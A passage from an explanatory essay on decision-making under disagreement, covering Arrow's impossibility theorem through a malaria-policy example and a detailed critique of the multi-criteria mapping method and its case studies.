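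Defenders of minimax regret can answer this problem by agreeing on the list of options before anyone calculates regrets, and leaving out any that the ministry would refuse to carry out. They could also argue that the crash programme is relevant because it shows how much the ministry could have achieved, since an added option can change the regrets only if it would be the best choice in at least one case. But this is a poor defence if the ministry would never run the programme. Under maximin, the problem does not arise here, because the ministry would hold back whether or not the crash programme was on the list.

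### Who chooses the futures and the standard?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust decision making is plausible only because people are tacitly relying on probabilities. Counting futures gives each one equal weight, and a reader could easily mistake 58 per cent of futures for a 58 per cent chance that Lake Powell stays high enough. The Bureau of Reclamation says it uses the percentages to rank options, not to predict success. But adding more dry futures could change the ranking as well as the percentages. The flows at which options fail are better evidence, because they depend much less on how many futures of each kind the analysts include.

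Mogensen and Thorstad also question why anyone should aim for a good enough result rather than the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that people who try to maximise value under this kind of uncertainty may be deceiving themselves. They recommend choosing the option that gives a satisfactory result in the widest range of circumstances.

Somebody still has to decide what is satisfactory. If the ministry will accept up to 50,000 extra malaria cases, staging and holding back are both satisfactory in either scenario, but if it will accept none, only holding back is. For the Colorado River, the bureau set the standards by holding three to six meetings with specialists on each resource, such as fish or electricity.

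Analysts can also choose scenarios to suit a client. For example, a company that sells engineered mosquitoes could commission forty scenarios in which the parasite never adapts. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the use of rules of thumb to select "plausible" scenarios among the criticisms of robust decision making. To address this, the bureau used statistical methods to cover a broad range of flows with few gaps. It also published an online tool in which people could test their own strategies and standards. By November 2025, the tool had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies.

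The choice of futures was still controversial. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that the draft plan's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity. A critic who expects the river to average 9 million acre-feet a year can avoid this dispute by checking the flows in the table, which suggest that only maximum operational flexibility would keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. But analysts can find the flow at which an option fails only if they test it in futures that are dry enough, so a client could still hide a weakness by leaving those futures out.

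## What Arrow's theorem shows about single verdicts

In the malaria example, everyone agreed to judge the options by the number of cases. Suppose people no longer agree on how to judge them, and the ministry can pay for only one of three measures: engineered mosquitoes, a vaccine or bed nets. It asks a doctor, an ecologist and a treasury official to rank the three. The doctor cares most about preventing deaths, the ecologist about wildlife and the treasury official about cost.

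| Assessor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Mosquitoes | Vaccine | Nets |
| Ecologist | Vaccine | Nets | Mosquitoes |
| Treasury official | Nets | Mosquitoes | Vaccine |

The ministry then holds a vote on each pair. Mosquitoes beat the vaccine by two votes to one, and the vaccine beats nets by two to one. Nets beat mosquitoes, also by two to one, even though the first two results would rank mosquitoes above nets. Whichever measure the ministry picks, two of its three assessors prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

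A knockout contest would produce a winner, but it would always be the option left out of the first vote. If the first vote were between mosquitoes and the vaccine, for example, nets would win the second. A chair who knew the rankings could therefore make any of the three win by choosing the order of the votes.

Stirling's argument about ambiguity relies on the American economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof of a general version of this problem. In his Nature article, Stirling argues that under ambiguity even sound science may fail to single out one policy, and that this follows from logic alone. He concludes that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms". In his 2003 paper on nuclear waste, he first says that nobody has an effective way to compare how strongly different people or groups prefer things. He then cites Arrow's proof as showing that, in a society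 with many different values, nobody can definitively combine even their rankings.

### The theorem and its conditions

Earlier writers had studied voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that people might want in a rule, and asked which rules have all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the result in its modern form. If there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting these four conditions:

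- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for any rankings the assessors might submit. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so three assessors can produce 2,197 combinations.
- The Pareto condition: if every assessor strictly prefers the vaccine to nets, the collective ranking must put the vaccine above nets.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options must depend only on how each assessor orders those two. If the ecologist comes to think less of the vaccine, this must not change the order of mosquitoes and nets.
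- Non-dictatorship: there must be no assessor whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think. An assessor who happens to agree with the result this time is not a dictator.

A collective ranking can contain ties but not cycles. Majority voting on pairs meets the last three conditions, but it gives no ranking for some sets of preferences, including those of the three assessors.

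The independence condition is the most controversial. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, violates it. Suppose the ministry adds insecticide spraying to the list and gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. The doctor ranks the options in the order mosquitoes, vaccine, nets, spraying. The other two assessors rank them vaccine, mosquitoes, nets, spraying. The vaccine wins by 11 points to 10. If the doctor moves the vaccine to last place, its score falls to 9 and mosquitoes win, although each assessor still prefers the same one of those two.

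This example shows why people might want the condition, since the doctor could win by misreporting the ranking. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. But the condition also excludes useful information. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that it treats options as irrelevant even when they are on the ballot. If the doctor ranks nets just below mosquitoes and the ecologist ranks several other measures between them, a committee might reasonably take that as a hint of how far apart each thinks the two are. Lehtinen, in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, points out that the theorem does not have far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions is unacceptable.

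### Why one assessor ends up deciding everything

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) starts with a rule that always gives a ranking and meets the first three conditions, then proves that the rule has a dictator. Three options are enough to illustrate his first proof.

1. Suppose every assessor ranks nets either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put nets first or last, even if the assessors are evenly split. If it did not, one of the other options, say mosquitoes, would be at least level with nets, and nets would be at least level with the vaccine. Now let every assessor move the vaccine above mosquitoes. Nobody has to change their view of nets to do this, because nets are at one end of every list. By independence, mosquitoes are still at least level with nets, and nets with the vaccine, so mosquitoes are at least level with the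 vaccine. But everyone now prefers the vaccine to mosquitoes, so the Pareto condition requires the opposite.
2. Start again with nets last on every list, and therefore last in the collective ranking. The assessors move nets to the top of their lists one at a time. When all of them have done so, nets must be first in the collective ranking. At some point, then, one assessor's move is the first to lift nets off the bottom, and by step 1 it lifts them straight to the top. Call this person the pivotal assessor.
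3. Let the pivotal assessor now rank mosquitoes first, nets second and the vaccine third. Those who moved earlier keep nets first, those who had not yet moved keep nets last, and all of them can order mosquitoes and the vaccine as they like. Everyone's order of mosquitoes and nets is the same as just before the pivotal move, when nets were at the bottom, so mosquitoes beat nets. Everyone's order of nets and the vaccine is the same as just after it, when nets were at the top, so nets beat the vaccine. Mosquitoes must therefore beat the vaccine, even if everyone else prefers the vaccine. By independence, this is true wherever anyone ranks nets. The same argument works with mosquitoes and the vaccine swapped, so the pivotal assessor always decides between those two.
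4. Repeat the argument with the vaccine in place of nets. This identifies an assessor who always decides between mosquitoes and nets. It must be the same person, because the pivotal assessor's move in step 2 changed the collective order of that pair. Similar reasoning covers the vaccine and nets, so one assessor decides everything.

Step 2 works because the group is finite, so somebody must make the first move that matters. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) outlines another kind of proof that also requires a finite number of people. It considers groups that can settle any question when their members agree, and shows that one such group must consist of a single person.

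D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, directly checks the case of three people ranking three options without ties. There are more than 10<sup>168</sup> ways to assign a collective ranking to every set of individual rankings, but the Pareto and independence conditions leave only eight candidates. Three are dictatorships. The other five are majority rule, a rule that sides with the minority unless everyone agrees, and three rules that each do the opposite of what one particular person wants unless everyone agrees. For each of these five, D'Antoni finds a set of individual rankings that produces a cycle.

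Asking for slightly less than a full ranking does not help much. A committee could rank the vaccine level with nets, and nets level with mosquitoes, without ranking the vaccine level with mosquitoes. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must still be consistent, every remaining rule gives some group the power to get its way when its members all agree, and lets each member stop the committee from ranking one option above another. If all three malaria assessors had this veto, all three measures would come out level, which would not help the ministry choose between them.

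### Adding strengths of preference

Arrow's rules use only each person's ranking of the options. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". Cost-benefit analysis does something very similar, because it values each person's gains and losses in pounds and adds them up. In his 2016 paper, Stirling cites Arrow against both risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, and calls a single combined preference function a "deeply irrational aim". But the theorem doesn't apply directly to methods that use more information than rankings.

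Suppose the three assessors score each measure out of 100. Their rankings are the same as before.

| Assessor | Mosquitoes | Vaccine | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Ecologist | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| Treasury official | 55 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | **155** | **170** | **150** |

The vaccine now wins and there is no cycle. However, adding the scores means counting a point from the doctor the same as a point from the ecologist or the treasury official. If the doctor's points count double, mosquitoes win with 245 points to the vaccine's 230. If the treasury official's count triple, nets win with 270 points to 265 for mosquitoes and 250 for the vaccine.

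The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this is a general problem. He extended Arrow's framework to include numerical utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, and found that a rule still cannot avoid the impossibility without some way of comparing one person's utilities with another's. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award, earlier theorists had avoided the difficult question of whether such comparisons are possible, which left them unable to say anything worthwhile about inequality.

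With comparisons, many rules become available, and they can disagree. A utilitarian adds up the points and chooses the vaccine. Someone using a rule based on John Rawls's difference principle compares the options' lowest scores and chooses nets, whose lowest is 45, against 40 for the vaccine and 10 for mosquitoes. Even if the assessors agree on what a point is worth, they still have to choose between these rules.

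The assessors could also grade the options, without having to say how much better one grade is than another. Each assessor could call each option excellent, good, fair or poor, and the ministry could rank the options by their middle grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this approach and showed that it avoids Arrow's impossibility. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that grading "changes the nature of voting". But the assessors need to use the words in the same way. If the ecologist calls a measure "poor" when the doctor would call the same performance "fair", the ministry may learn no more from the grades than it did from the rankings, and a similar impossibility returns.

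### Options along a line

Some sets of rankings never produce a cycle. The ministry's earlier choice was between releasing the mosquitoes now, releasing them in stages and holding them back. These options lie along a line from fast to slow. The doctor might prefer releasing now, then releasing in stages, then holding back. The ecologist might have the opposite ranking, and the treasury official might prefer releasing in stages, then holding back, then releasing now. Each has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

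Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a ranking. The middle voter's favourite wins. Here the middle voter is the treasury official, whose favourite, a staged release, beats both releasing now and holding back by two votes to one.

Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle cannot be single-peaked along any line. In the malaria rankings, the ecologist puts mosquitoes last, the treasury official puts the vaccine last and the doctor puts nets last, so whichever measure goes in the middle of the line, one of them ranks it below the other two.

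Preferences tend to be single-peaked when people care about the same feature of the options, even if they want different amounts of it. Ambiguity often means that people care about different features. Black's result is therefore likely to help a ministry that has decided to release mosquitoes and is arguing about speed, but less likely to help one that is comparing mosquitoes with nets. Discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peaked, and Christian List and colleagues found evidence of this in 2013. A committee that talked for long enough might come to see the malaria decision as mainly a question of cost, but some members could fairly object that this leaves out what they care about most.

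### From people to criteria

A risk assessor combines different kinds of harm rather than votes, so Stirling's argument needs a version of the theorem about criteria. Deaths, wildlife and cost, as three criteria used by one person, can take the place of the doctor, the ecologist and the treasury official. If that person prefers whichever option is better on more criteria, their preferences form the same cycle. Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that this explains why people in experiments often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in 1986.

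The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not carry over to moral criteria. Unlike a person, who could rank the same options in many ways, a criterion ranks them in only one, so there is no reason to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking. For example, fewer deaths are better than more, whatever anyone thinks, so a rule for weighing deaths doesn't need to allow for the opposite.

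Her objection is weaker when an agency has to choose its method before it has the test results. Arrow assumed unrestricted domain because people may need to choose a rule before they know anyone's preferences. A ministry may likewise not yet know whether nets or the vaccine will do less harm to wildlife. It knows whether a higher or lower score is better on each criterion, but not how the options will rank.

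Other theorists have proved versions of the theorem that use only one set of rankings, and so avoid Hurley's objection. These versions replace independence with a neutrality condition, under which any two pairs of options with the same pattern of rankings must get the same verdict. Neutrality is a bad condition for technology appraisal. Suppose A prevents 10,000 more deaths than B and costs £1 more, while C prevents one more death than D and costs £1 billion more. In both pairs, the first option is better on deaths and worse on cost, so under neutrality anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed the condition with a similar example about sharing chocolate.

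Philosophers have had the same argument about science. Samir Okasha used the theorem in 2011 to question whether scientists can rationally choose between theories by combining criteria such as simplicity and fit to the data. Jacob Stegenga argued in 2013 that it limits how people can combine different kinds of evidence, which would matter to an agency weighing laboratory studies, field trials and disease statistics for the same chemical. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 that evidence bears on theories together rather than one at a time, and that this rules out some of the combinations Stegenga's argument needs.

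The neutrality example also shows that rankings omit the size of the differences between options, which assessors usually know because they can count deaths and pounds. To combine the criteria, they also need an exchange rate, such as how many pounds it is worth spending to prevent a death. Setting that rate is the same problem as comparing the doctor's points with the ecologist's.

### Who sets the exchange rate?

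A defender of Stirling can reply that Sen's way of avoiding the theorem leads back to ambiguity. A method that compares people's gains and losses avoids the theorem only because somebody has decided how to compare them, and people dispute that decision. If analysts measure harm by what people would pay to avoid it, richer people tend to count for more. Giving everyone's losses equal weight, or giving extra weight to the losses of the poor, is also a value judgement. In the electricity studies, researchers greatly changed their estimates by valuing lost years of life instead of deaths, and they cannot use Arrow's or Sen's work to decide between the two measures.

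This is a good reply, but Stirling overstates it in the 2003 paper when he writes that even the most optimistic proponents of rational choice accept that there is no effective way to compare strengths of preference. Utilitarians make such comparisons, and Sen worked out which rules they make possible. It would be more accurate to say that people often disagree about the comparisons and that no calculation can settle the disagreement.

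Sometimes this disagreement does not affect the decision. In the table of scores, the vaccine wins as long as no assessor's points are worth at least a third more than another's. Committee members who disagree about the weights but all stay within that limit can recommend the vaccine without settling their disagreement. If some members would count the doctor's points double, the committee can report that the choice between mosquitoes and the vaccine depends on how much the doctor's points count.

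The reply also changes the basis for Stirling's conclusion. If the difficulty is that people dispute the exchange rate, a critic of cost-benefit analysis can point to that dispute and doesn't need Arrow's theorem. Even one person working alone would have difficulty setting the rate, because data on deaths and costs cannot show how much a death should count.

### How far the theorem supports Stirling

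The theorem supports Stirling's view that a committee cannot count on a neutral procedure to produce its verdict. No rule that meets all the theorem's conditions can guarantee a collective ranking from individual rankings alone. The committee has to relax a condition or bring in further information, and reasonable people can disagree about which to do. Stirling's complaint is justified if the committee calls its verdict "science" without disclosing that choice.

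A group with no guarantee of an answer may still have one. If three people each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of them. Many disagreements therefore still leave a clear majority winner, although these figures don't show how often real committees will meet a cycle, since their rankings aren't random. A committee can check whether its own rankings produce a cycle before deciding that it has a problem.

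Whether a definitive science-based decision is a contradiction in terms depends on what "definitive" means. If it means that evidence determines the choice without any value judgement, Stirling is right where values are disputed, but the reason is simpler than Arrow's theorem. Evidence does not determine how much of one value to give up for another. If "definitive" means only that a regulator has reached one decision using stated evidence, weights and rules, there is no contradiction.

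The theorem also does not show that aiming for a combined verdict is irrational. Arrow described his conditions as value judgements and accepted that some are unsuitable in some settings. A committee that uses the Borda count gives up independence, and one that adds comparable scores uses information that Arrow excluded. People may have good objections to either method, but neither is illogical. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists had no need to treat the theorem as a disturbing paradox, and that doing so led many to regard work on social welfare as a dead end.

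Stirling's inference would also count against the democratic procedures he recommends for dealing with ambiguity. If Arrow's theorem made every combined verdict irrational, it would count against elections and citizens' panels as much as against cost-benefit analysis. The political scientist William Riker used the theorem in 1982 to argue against the idea that democracy can carry out the will of the people. Sen draws the opposite lesson in *Social choice and social welfare*, that the theorem and the research it inspired have greatly improved people's ability to reason about collective decisions.

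Multi-criteria mapping, the method Stirling uses, avoids the theorem by displaying the participants' rankings without combining them. The minister who reads the results still has to choose between mosquitoes, the vaccine and nets. He or she can give reasons for preferring one even if no voting rule would have picked it.

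## Comparing options with multi-criteria mapping

In multi-criteria mapping, software calculates an overall result for each participant from their own criteria, scores and weights. The researchers publish these results side by side, with the reasons participants gave. The *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) gives the current instructions. It describes the method as a way of exploring a choice and warns against using it only to produce a single final view. Stirling calls exploring the choice "opening up" an appraisal and producing a single view "closing it down".

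### Setting up a project

A project starts with a question that all sides accept as fair, such as "How can this country reduce malaria?" The researchers then define a set of core options, which every participant must appraise so that the results can be compared. Coburn and colleagues suggest no more than six core options when members of the public take part. Participants can add their own options, but the researchers' control of the core list is still the main exception to the rule that the participant should be "in the driving seat". The manual advises the team to ask which missing option is the most obvious, and to have an outside panel check the list on sensitive topics.

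The researchers look for participants with as wide a range of views as possible, including people who would gain or lose from each option, and ask each candidate who else should take part. Participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. In published results, the researchers identify them by labels such as "government official", which participants can help choose.

### The interview

| Stage | Minutes | What the participant does |
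|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10–20 | Asks questions and decides whether to allow a recording |
| Identify options | 10–20 | Goes through the core options and adds any that are missing |
| Define criteria | 10–20 | Names the factors that make one option better than another |
| Assess scores | 60–90 | Gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion |
| Assign weights | 10–20 | Decides how much each criterion matters, then looks at the overall result |
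| Close | 10–20 | Confirms that the result is a fair picture of their view |

The stages add up to between 110 and 190 minutes. Coburn and colleagues expect most interviews to take two hours and set a maximum of three, so not every stage can run to its limit. Participants can go back to an earlier stage at any time.

Most people start with three or four criteria, and about twelve is the practical limit. Researchers can supply a list of criteria in advance, but the manual advises against this because it could steer people. Criteria should not overlap, so if "cost to industry" is one criterion, "cost to society" should leave out industry's costs. Each criterion applies to every option. An ecologist who worries about how engineered mosquitoes affect wildlife therefore also has to consider how the insecticide on bed nets affects wildlife.

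Participants give two scores because a single score would hide their doubts. For example, a doctor might give mosquitoes a low score for preventing deaths if the malaria parasite adapts and a high score if it doesn't. The gap between the scores can also reflect differences between places, or assumptions that reasonable people dispute. The interviewer types in the reasons, and the software requires a note for the highest and lowest scores on each criterion. Coburn and colleagues consider these notes at least as important as the numbers.

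The two scores are meant to cover what the participant thinks is "reasonably likely". Interviewers attach a probability to the range only if the participant wants one, so one person may ignore anything with less than a one-in-four chance while another includes one-in-a-hundred disasters. A wide range could mean that someone knows little about an option, or only that they are more reluctant to leave out unlikely outcomes.

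Scores also measure value, so participants cannot simply copy them from a table of costs or deaths. A gap of 20 points should matter twice as much to the participant as a gap of 10, wherever it falls on the scale. Someone who thinks the first £10 million of spending matters more than the tenth £10 million has to reflect that in the scores.

The manual recommends setting the weights by giving the least important criterion 10 points and working upwards. A chart then shows the overall result, and the interviewer asks whether anything in it is surprising. Participants can change their weights freely. They are supposed to change their scores only for a concrete reason, such as something they forgot, not just because they dislike the result. If they do so anyway, the interviewer should not stop them. The manual advises interviewers who suspect that someone is trying to rig the result to ask for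 reasons and write down the suspicion afterwards. Someone determined to make nets win can therefore do so, but they will have to give reasons that other people can read.

### Options that people reject on principle

Some people think certain options are unacceptable whatever their benefits. An ecologist might hold that nobody should release an organism that cannot be recalled. Multi-criteria mapping treats such a view as a principle rather than a criterion. The participant marks each option as acceptable or unacceptable, and the chart shows the unacceptable ones as ruled out. A principle can also set a minimum. A doctor might reject any measure that prevents fewer than 1,000 deaths a year, but above that level be willing to trade lives against cost.

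Many economists would call this irrational, because it means that no benefit could make up for breaking the principle. Coburn and colleagues reply that a dictionary works the same way, since every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. The comparison shows that people can rank things consistently without trade-offs, but not that a particular principle is wise. An economist could still ask the ecologist how many deaths they would accept to uphold the rule.

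Even so, a minister benefits from knowing which objections are matters of principle. The ecologist has ruled out mosquitoes on principle, so the minister knows that a cheaper or faster programme would not change the ecologist's mind. A low score alone might have suggested that it would.

### Calculating the result

Three formulas turn the scores and weights into an overall result for each option. In the first, *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the score of option *i* on criterion *j*. *C*<sub>j</sub><sup>min</sup> and *C*<sub>j</sub><sup>max</sup> are the lowest and highest scores that the participant gave any option on that criterion.

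- Normalised score: *s*<sub>ij</sub> = (*P*<sub>ij</sub> − *C*<sub>j</sub><sup>min</sup>) / (*C*<sub>j</sub><sup>max</sup> − *C*<sub>j</sub><sup>min</sup>)
- Normalised weight: *w*<sub>j</sub> = *n*<sub>j</sub> / Σ*n*<sub>j</sub>, where *n*<sub>j</sub> is the weight the participant entered and Σ*n*<sub>j</sub> is the total of all their weights
- Overall result: *r*<sub>i</sub> = Σ*w*<sub>j</sub>*s*<sub>ij</sub>, the sum of the option's normalised scores, each multiplied by its weight

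The first formula puts every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1, so participants can use whatever scale they like. The software calculates the overall result once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones. Coburn and colleagues call this result a "rank", meaning a number on a scale rather than a position such as first or second.

Suppose a doctor and an ecologist compare engineered mosquitoes, a vaccine and bed nets. The doctor scores the options out of 100 and the ecologist scores them out of 10. Higher scores are always better, so a high score for cost means the option is cheap.

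| | Doctor: preventing deaths (weight 40) | Doctor: speed (weight 10) | Ecologist: wildlife (weight 30) | Ecologist: cost (weight 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 10–90 | 20–40 | 0–5 | 4–8 |
| Vaccine | 50–70 | 40–60 | 9–10 | 0–3 |
| Nets | 30–50 | 80–100 | 6–8 | 7–10 |

The doctor's scores for preventing deaths run from 10 to 90. The vaccine's pessimistic score of 50 is halfway along that range, so it becomes 0.5. Its pessimistic score for speed is a quarter of the way from 20 to 100, so it becomes 0.25. The doctor's weights become 0.8 for preventing deaths and 0.2 for speed. The vaccine's pessimistic result is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, or 45 out of 100. The next table gives all the results.

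| | Doctor | Ecologist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 0–85 | 16–62 | 8–73.5 |
| Vaccine | 45–70 | 54–72 | 49.5–71 |
| Nets | 35–60 | 64–88 | 49.5–74 |

The ecologist ranks the mosquito option last on both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. The doctor ranks it first on optimistic assumptions and last on pessimistic ones. On both sets of assumptions, the doctor prefers the vaccine to nets by 10 points, while the ecologist prefers nets by 10 points or more. A minister who saw only the averages would think the vaccine and nets were nearly level, although neither participant thinks so.

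The low end of each range combines the worst cases on every criterion, and the high end combines the best. The doctor's zero for mosquitoes, for example, combines the worst case for deaths with the worst case for speed. If those two cases could not happen together, the true range would be narrower, and a reader could learn this only from the notes.

### When a new option changes the order of the others

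The first formula depends on the best and worst scores among all the options, so adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Suppose someone compares only nets and insecticide spraying, with a weight of 60 on preventing deaths and 40 on cost, and is sure enough to give single scores instead of ranges. They then remember the vaccine and add it, scoring it far above the top of their scale for preventing deaths, which the software allows.

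| | Preventing deaths | Cost | Result without the vaccine | Result with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 60 | 40 | **60** | 12 |
| Spraying | 40 | 50 | 40 | **40** |
| Vaccine | 140 | 45 | – | 80 |

Adding the vaccine moves nets from ahead of spraying to behind it, even though the participant has not changed either option's scores. Without the vaccine, the 20-point advantage of nets in preventing deaths was the whole range on that criterion, so it counted for the full weight of 60. With the vaccine, the range is 100 points and the same advantage counts for only 12. If the vaccine then turned out to be unavailable, a minister who took the next option on the list would choose spraying. Arrow's independence condition was meant to prevent the ranking of two options from depending on other options in this way.

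Coburn and colleagues do not describe this reversal, but they explain how to avoid it in section 12.3 of the manual. They say a weight should reflect the importance of the difference between the best and worst options on a criterion, not the importance of the criterion in general. A large gain on a minor criterion can matter more than a tiny gain on a vital one. The vaccine makes the range for preventing deaths five times as wide, so the participant should also multiply that criterion's weight by five, from 60 to 300. With weights of 300 and 40, nets score 18 and spraying 12, and the original order returns.

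People are unlikely to do this without help. The software shows the best and worst options beside each weight as a reminder, but according to the manual, interviewers need not spend much time on the point and can rely on participants to notice anything strange in the final chart. Interviewers would do better to repeat the weighting whenever a new option sets a new highest or lowest score. They could also fix the ends of each scale at the start, for example at no deaths prevented and all deaths prevented, so that new options cannot move them.

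The same formula affects comparisons between people. Group charts leave out the options that individuals added, because other participants did not score them, but the formula still includes those options when finding the highest and lowest scores. An option that one participant added can therefore shift that person's results for the core options without appearing on the group's chart. The formula also includes options that a participant has ruled out on principle.

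### Putting participants into groups

After the interviews, researchers sort the participants into groups, which the manual calls "perspectives". They might first group people by where they work, then try other arrangements and see how the results change. They also group similar criteria into "issues" and similar options into "clusters". Coburn and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to do this grouping.

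Researchers can also group people by patterns in their answers, including their scores and results. This helps describe the disagreement, but it can be circular. If a team puts everyone who favours nets in one group and everyone who favours the vaccine in another, the groups will inevitably disagree. A difference between groups is better evidence when the team chose the groups before looking at the results. For instance, the minister would learn something if industry scientists and campaigners, grouped in advance, disagreed mainly about cost.

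The software plots each group's average pessimistic and optimistic results, along with the most extreme ones. Averages can exaggerate agreement, as they did for the vaccine and nets. The extremes show the full range but not whether most people are near its middle.

### Problems with the measures of disagreement

Multi-criteria mapping charts a group's uncertainty and ambiguity separately. "Uncertainty" is how unsure people are of their own scores, and "ambiguity" is how much they disagree with each other. But the formulas that Coburn and colleagues print for "mean interval uncertainty" and "mean ambiguity" always give equal values.

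To find the mean interval uncertainty, the analyst subtracts each person's pessimistic result from their optimistic one and averages the differences. To find the mean ambiguity, the analyst subtracts the average pessimistic result from the average optimistic one. The two calculations always give the same number, because the average of a set of differences equals the difference between the averages.

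Suppose one participant's range for nets is 0.1 to 0.3 and another's is 0.7 to 0.9. Each range is 0.2 wide, so the mean interval uncertainty is 0.2. The average pessimistic result is 0.4 and the average optimistic result is 0.6, so the mean ambiguity is also 0.2. The mean ambiguity would still be 0.2 if both participants had agreed completely and given a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

The manual's glossary defines ambiguity differently, as the distance from the lowest pessimistic result in the group to the highest optimistic one. This gives 0.8 for the two participants, which reflects their disagreement much better. But it would also give 0.8 if both had said 0.1 to 0.9, even though they would then be in full agreement and just very unsure. Comparing the midpoints of people's ranges would separate disagreement from uncertainty. The midpoints are 0.6 apart in the first case (0.2 and 0.8) and identical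 in the second. Until someone corrects the formula, readers of an ambiguity chart are better off ignoring the bars, which show the mean, and looking at the lines, which show the full span.

A third measure, "ratio uncertainty", divides the width of a range by its midpoint, so that a given width counts for more when an option scores poorly. The measure fails for the option with the lowest score on a criterion, because normalisation always turns that score into zero. The width of a range that starts at zero is twice its midpoint, so the ratio is 2 whether the range covers one point or the whole scale. If the range has no width, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

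The current manual also describes "merit orders", which put the options into one overall order for the whole group. For each participant and each pair of options, the analyst works out a "separation". With *O* for an option's optimistic result and *P* for its pessimistic one, the separation between A and B is:

|*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> + *O*<sub>A</sub> − *O*<sub>B</sub>| / (2 × (the higher *O* − the lower *P*))

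An option's merit is the sum of its separations from the other options, counting those in its favour as positive and those against it as negative. The formula gives most influence to people who express no doubt. If the doctor scores the vaccine at exactly 51 and nets at exactly 50, the separation is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1, the largest possible. If the ecologist scores nets at 60–90 and the vaccine at 10–40, the separation is 100 / (2 × 80) = 0.625. The vaccine ranks higher overall because the doctor's one-point preference counts for more than the ecologist's fifty-point preference.

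A merit order also combines individual preferences into a single result, and Coburn and colleagues warn elsewhere in the manual that such results can be highly misleading. They recommend showing the merit order with charts of the individual preferences, which a minister should look at first.

### The study of genetically modified crops

The pilot study concerned GM oilseed rape in Britain. Stirling and Mayer published the report, *Rethinking risk*, in 1999, and a journal article followed two years later. Sue Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a non-governmental organisation. According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, the researchers interviewed twelve leading figures from companies that produced GM crops, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, university institutes and environmental organisations. The participants compared several ways of growing oilseed rape, with and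 without GM crops.

This was a broader question than whether a particular GM crop is safe. Regulators who consider only one crop cannot find out that another way of farming would do less harm. In *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* (2001), Stirling and Mayer concluded that the method was feasible and claimed only "modest insights" for policy. That caution was sensible, because twelve interviews can't establish which way of growing oilseed rape is best, though they can reveal why informed people disagree.

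Unilever, a multinational food company with a commercial interest in GM food, paid for the study, in consultation with Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer groups. Christine Drury, then Unilever's strategy director, worked on it with Stirling and Mayer. GeneWatch's involvement and the range of people interviewed gave some protection against bias, but a sponsor can still influence a study through its question and choice of options.

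Stirling recalls that Unilever's support helped to attract senior government attention. Several civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when the researchers finally presented the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she was very positive and immediately saw the value of laying out different views on a range of options. Stirling concluded that the people around her were the real obstacle.

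This is his own account of one minister, and he does not mention any decision that the results changed. Mowlam and her officials may also have reacted differently because they had different jobs. Twelve rankings are little help to an official who has to write a single recommendation, but a minister who has to make the choice and defend it against critics can use them to anticipate their objections.

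### Obesity, antibiotic resistance and the climate

Later studies have been much larger. Between 2003 and 2006, Erik Millstone led 27 researchers in a European project on obesity. The University of Sussex reports that they interviewed more than 180 people in nine countries about twelve policies, including food labelling, taxes, limits on advertising and changes to transport planning. With about twenty people per country, the project could compare arguments between countries but not measure national opinion.

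In a study of antibiotic resistance, people from six European countries compared six policies for encouraging the development and use of diagnostic tests, which can help manage resistance. On balance, participants favoured incentives to use the tests over the other policies. They were more divided over a protected market. Greek participants, and to some extent Dutch ones, liked it notably better than German, Spanish and British participants did. Coburn and colleagues use this to illustrate how merit orders can reveal differences between countries. But because of how separations work, part of a difference could come from participants in one country giving narrower ranges.

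A study that began in 2012 at the University of East Anglia shows how much the list of options matters. Other assessments had often compared climate engineering proposals mainly with one another. Jason Chilvers, Rob Bellamy and their colleagues also included ways of cutting emissions, such as renewable energy and lower-carbon living. Participants disagreed widely and were very unsure of their scores, but they consistently rated the engineering proposals below the ways of cutting emissions. A study of climate engineering alone would have identified the best engineering proposal but not this preference.

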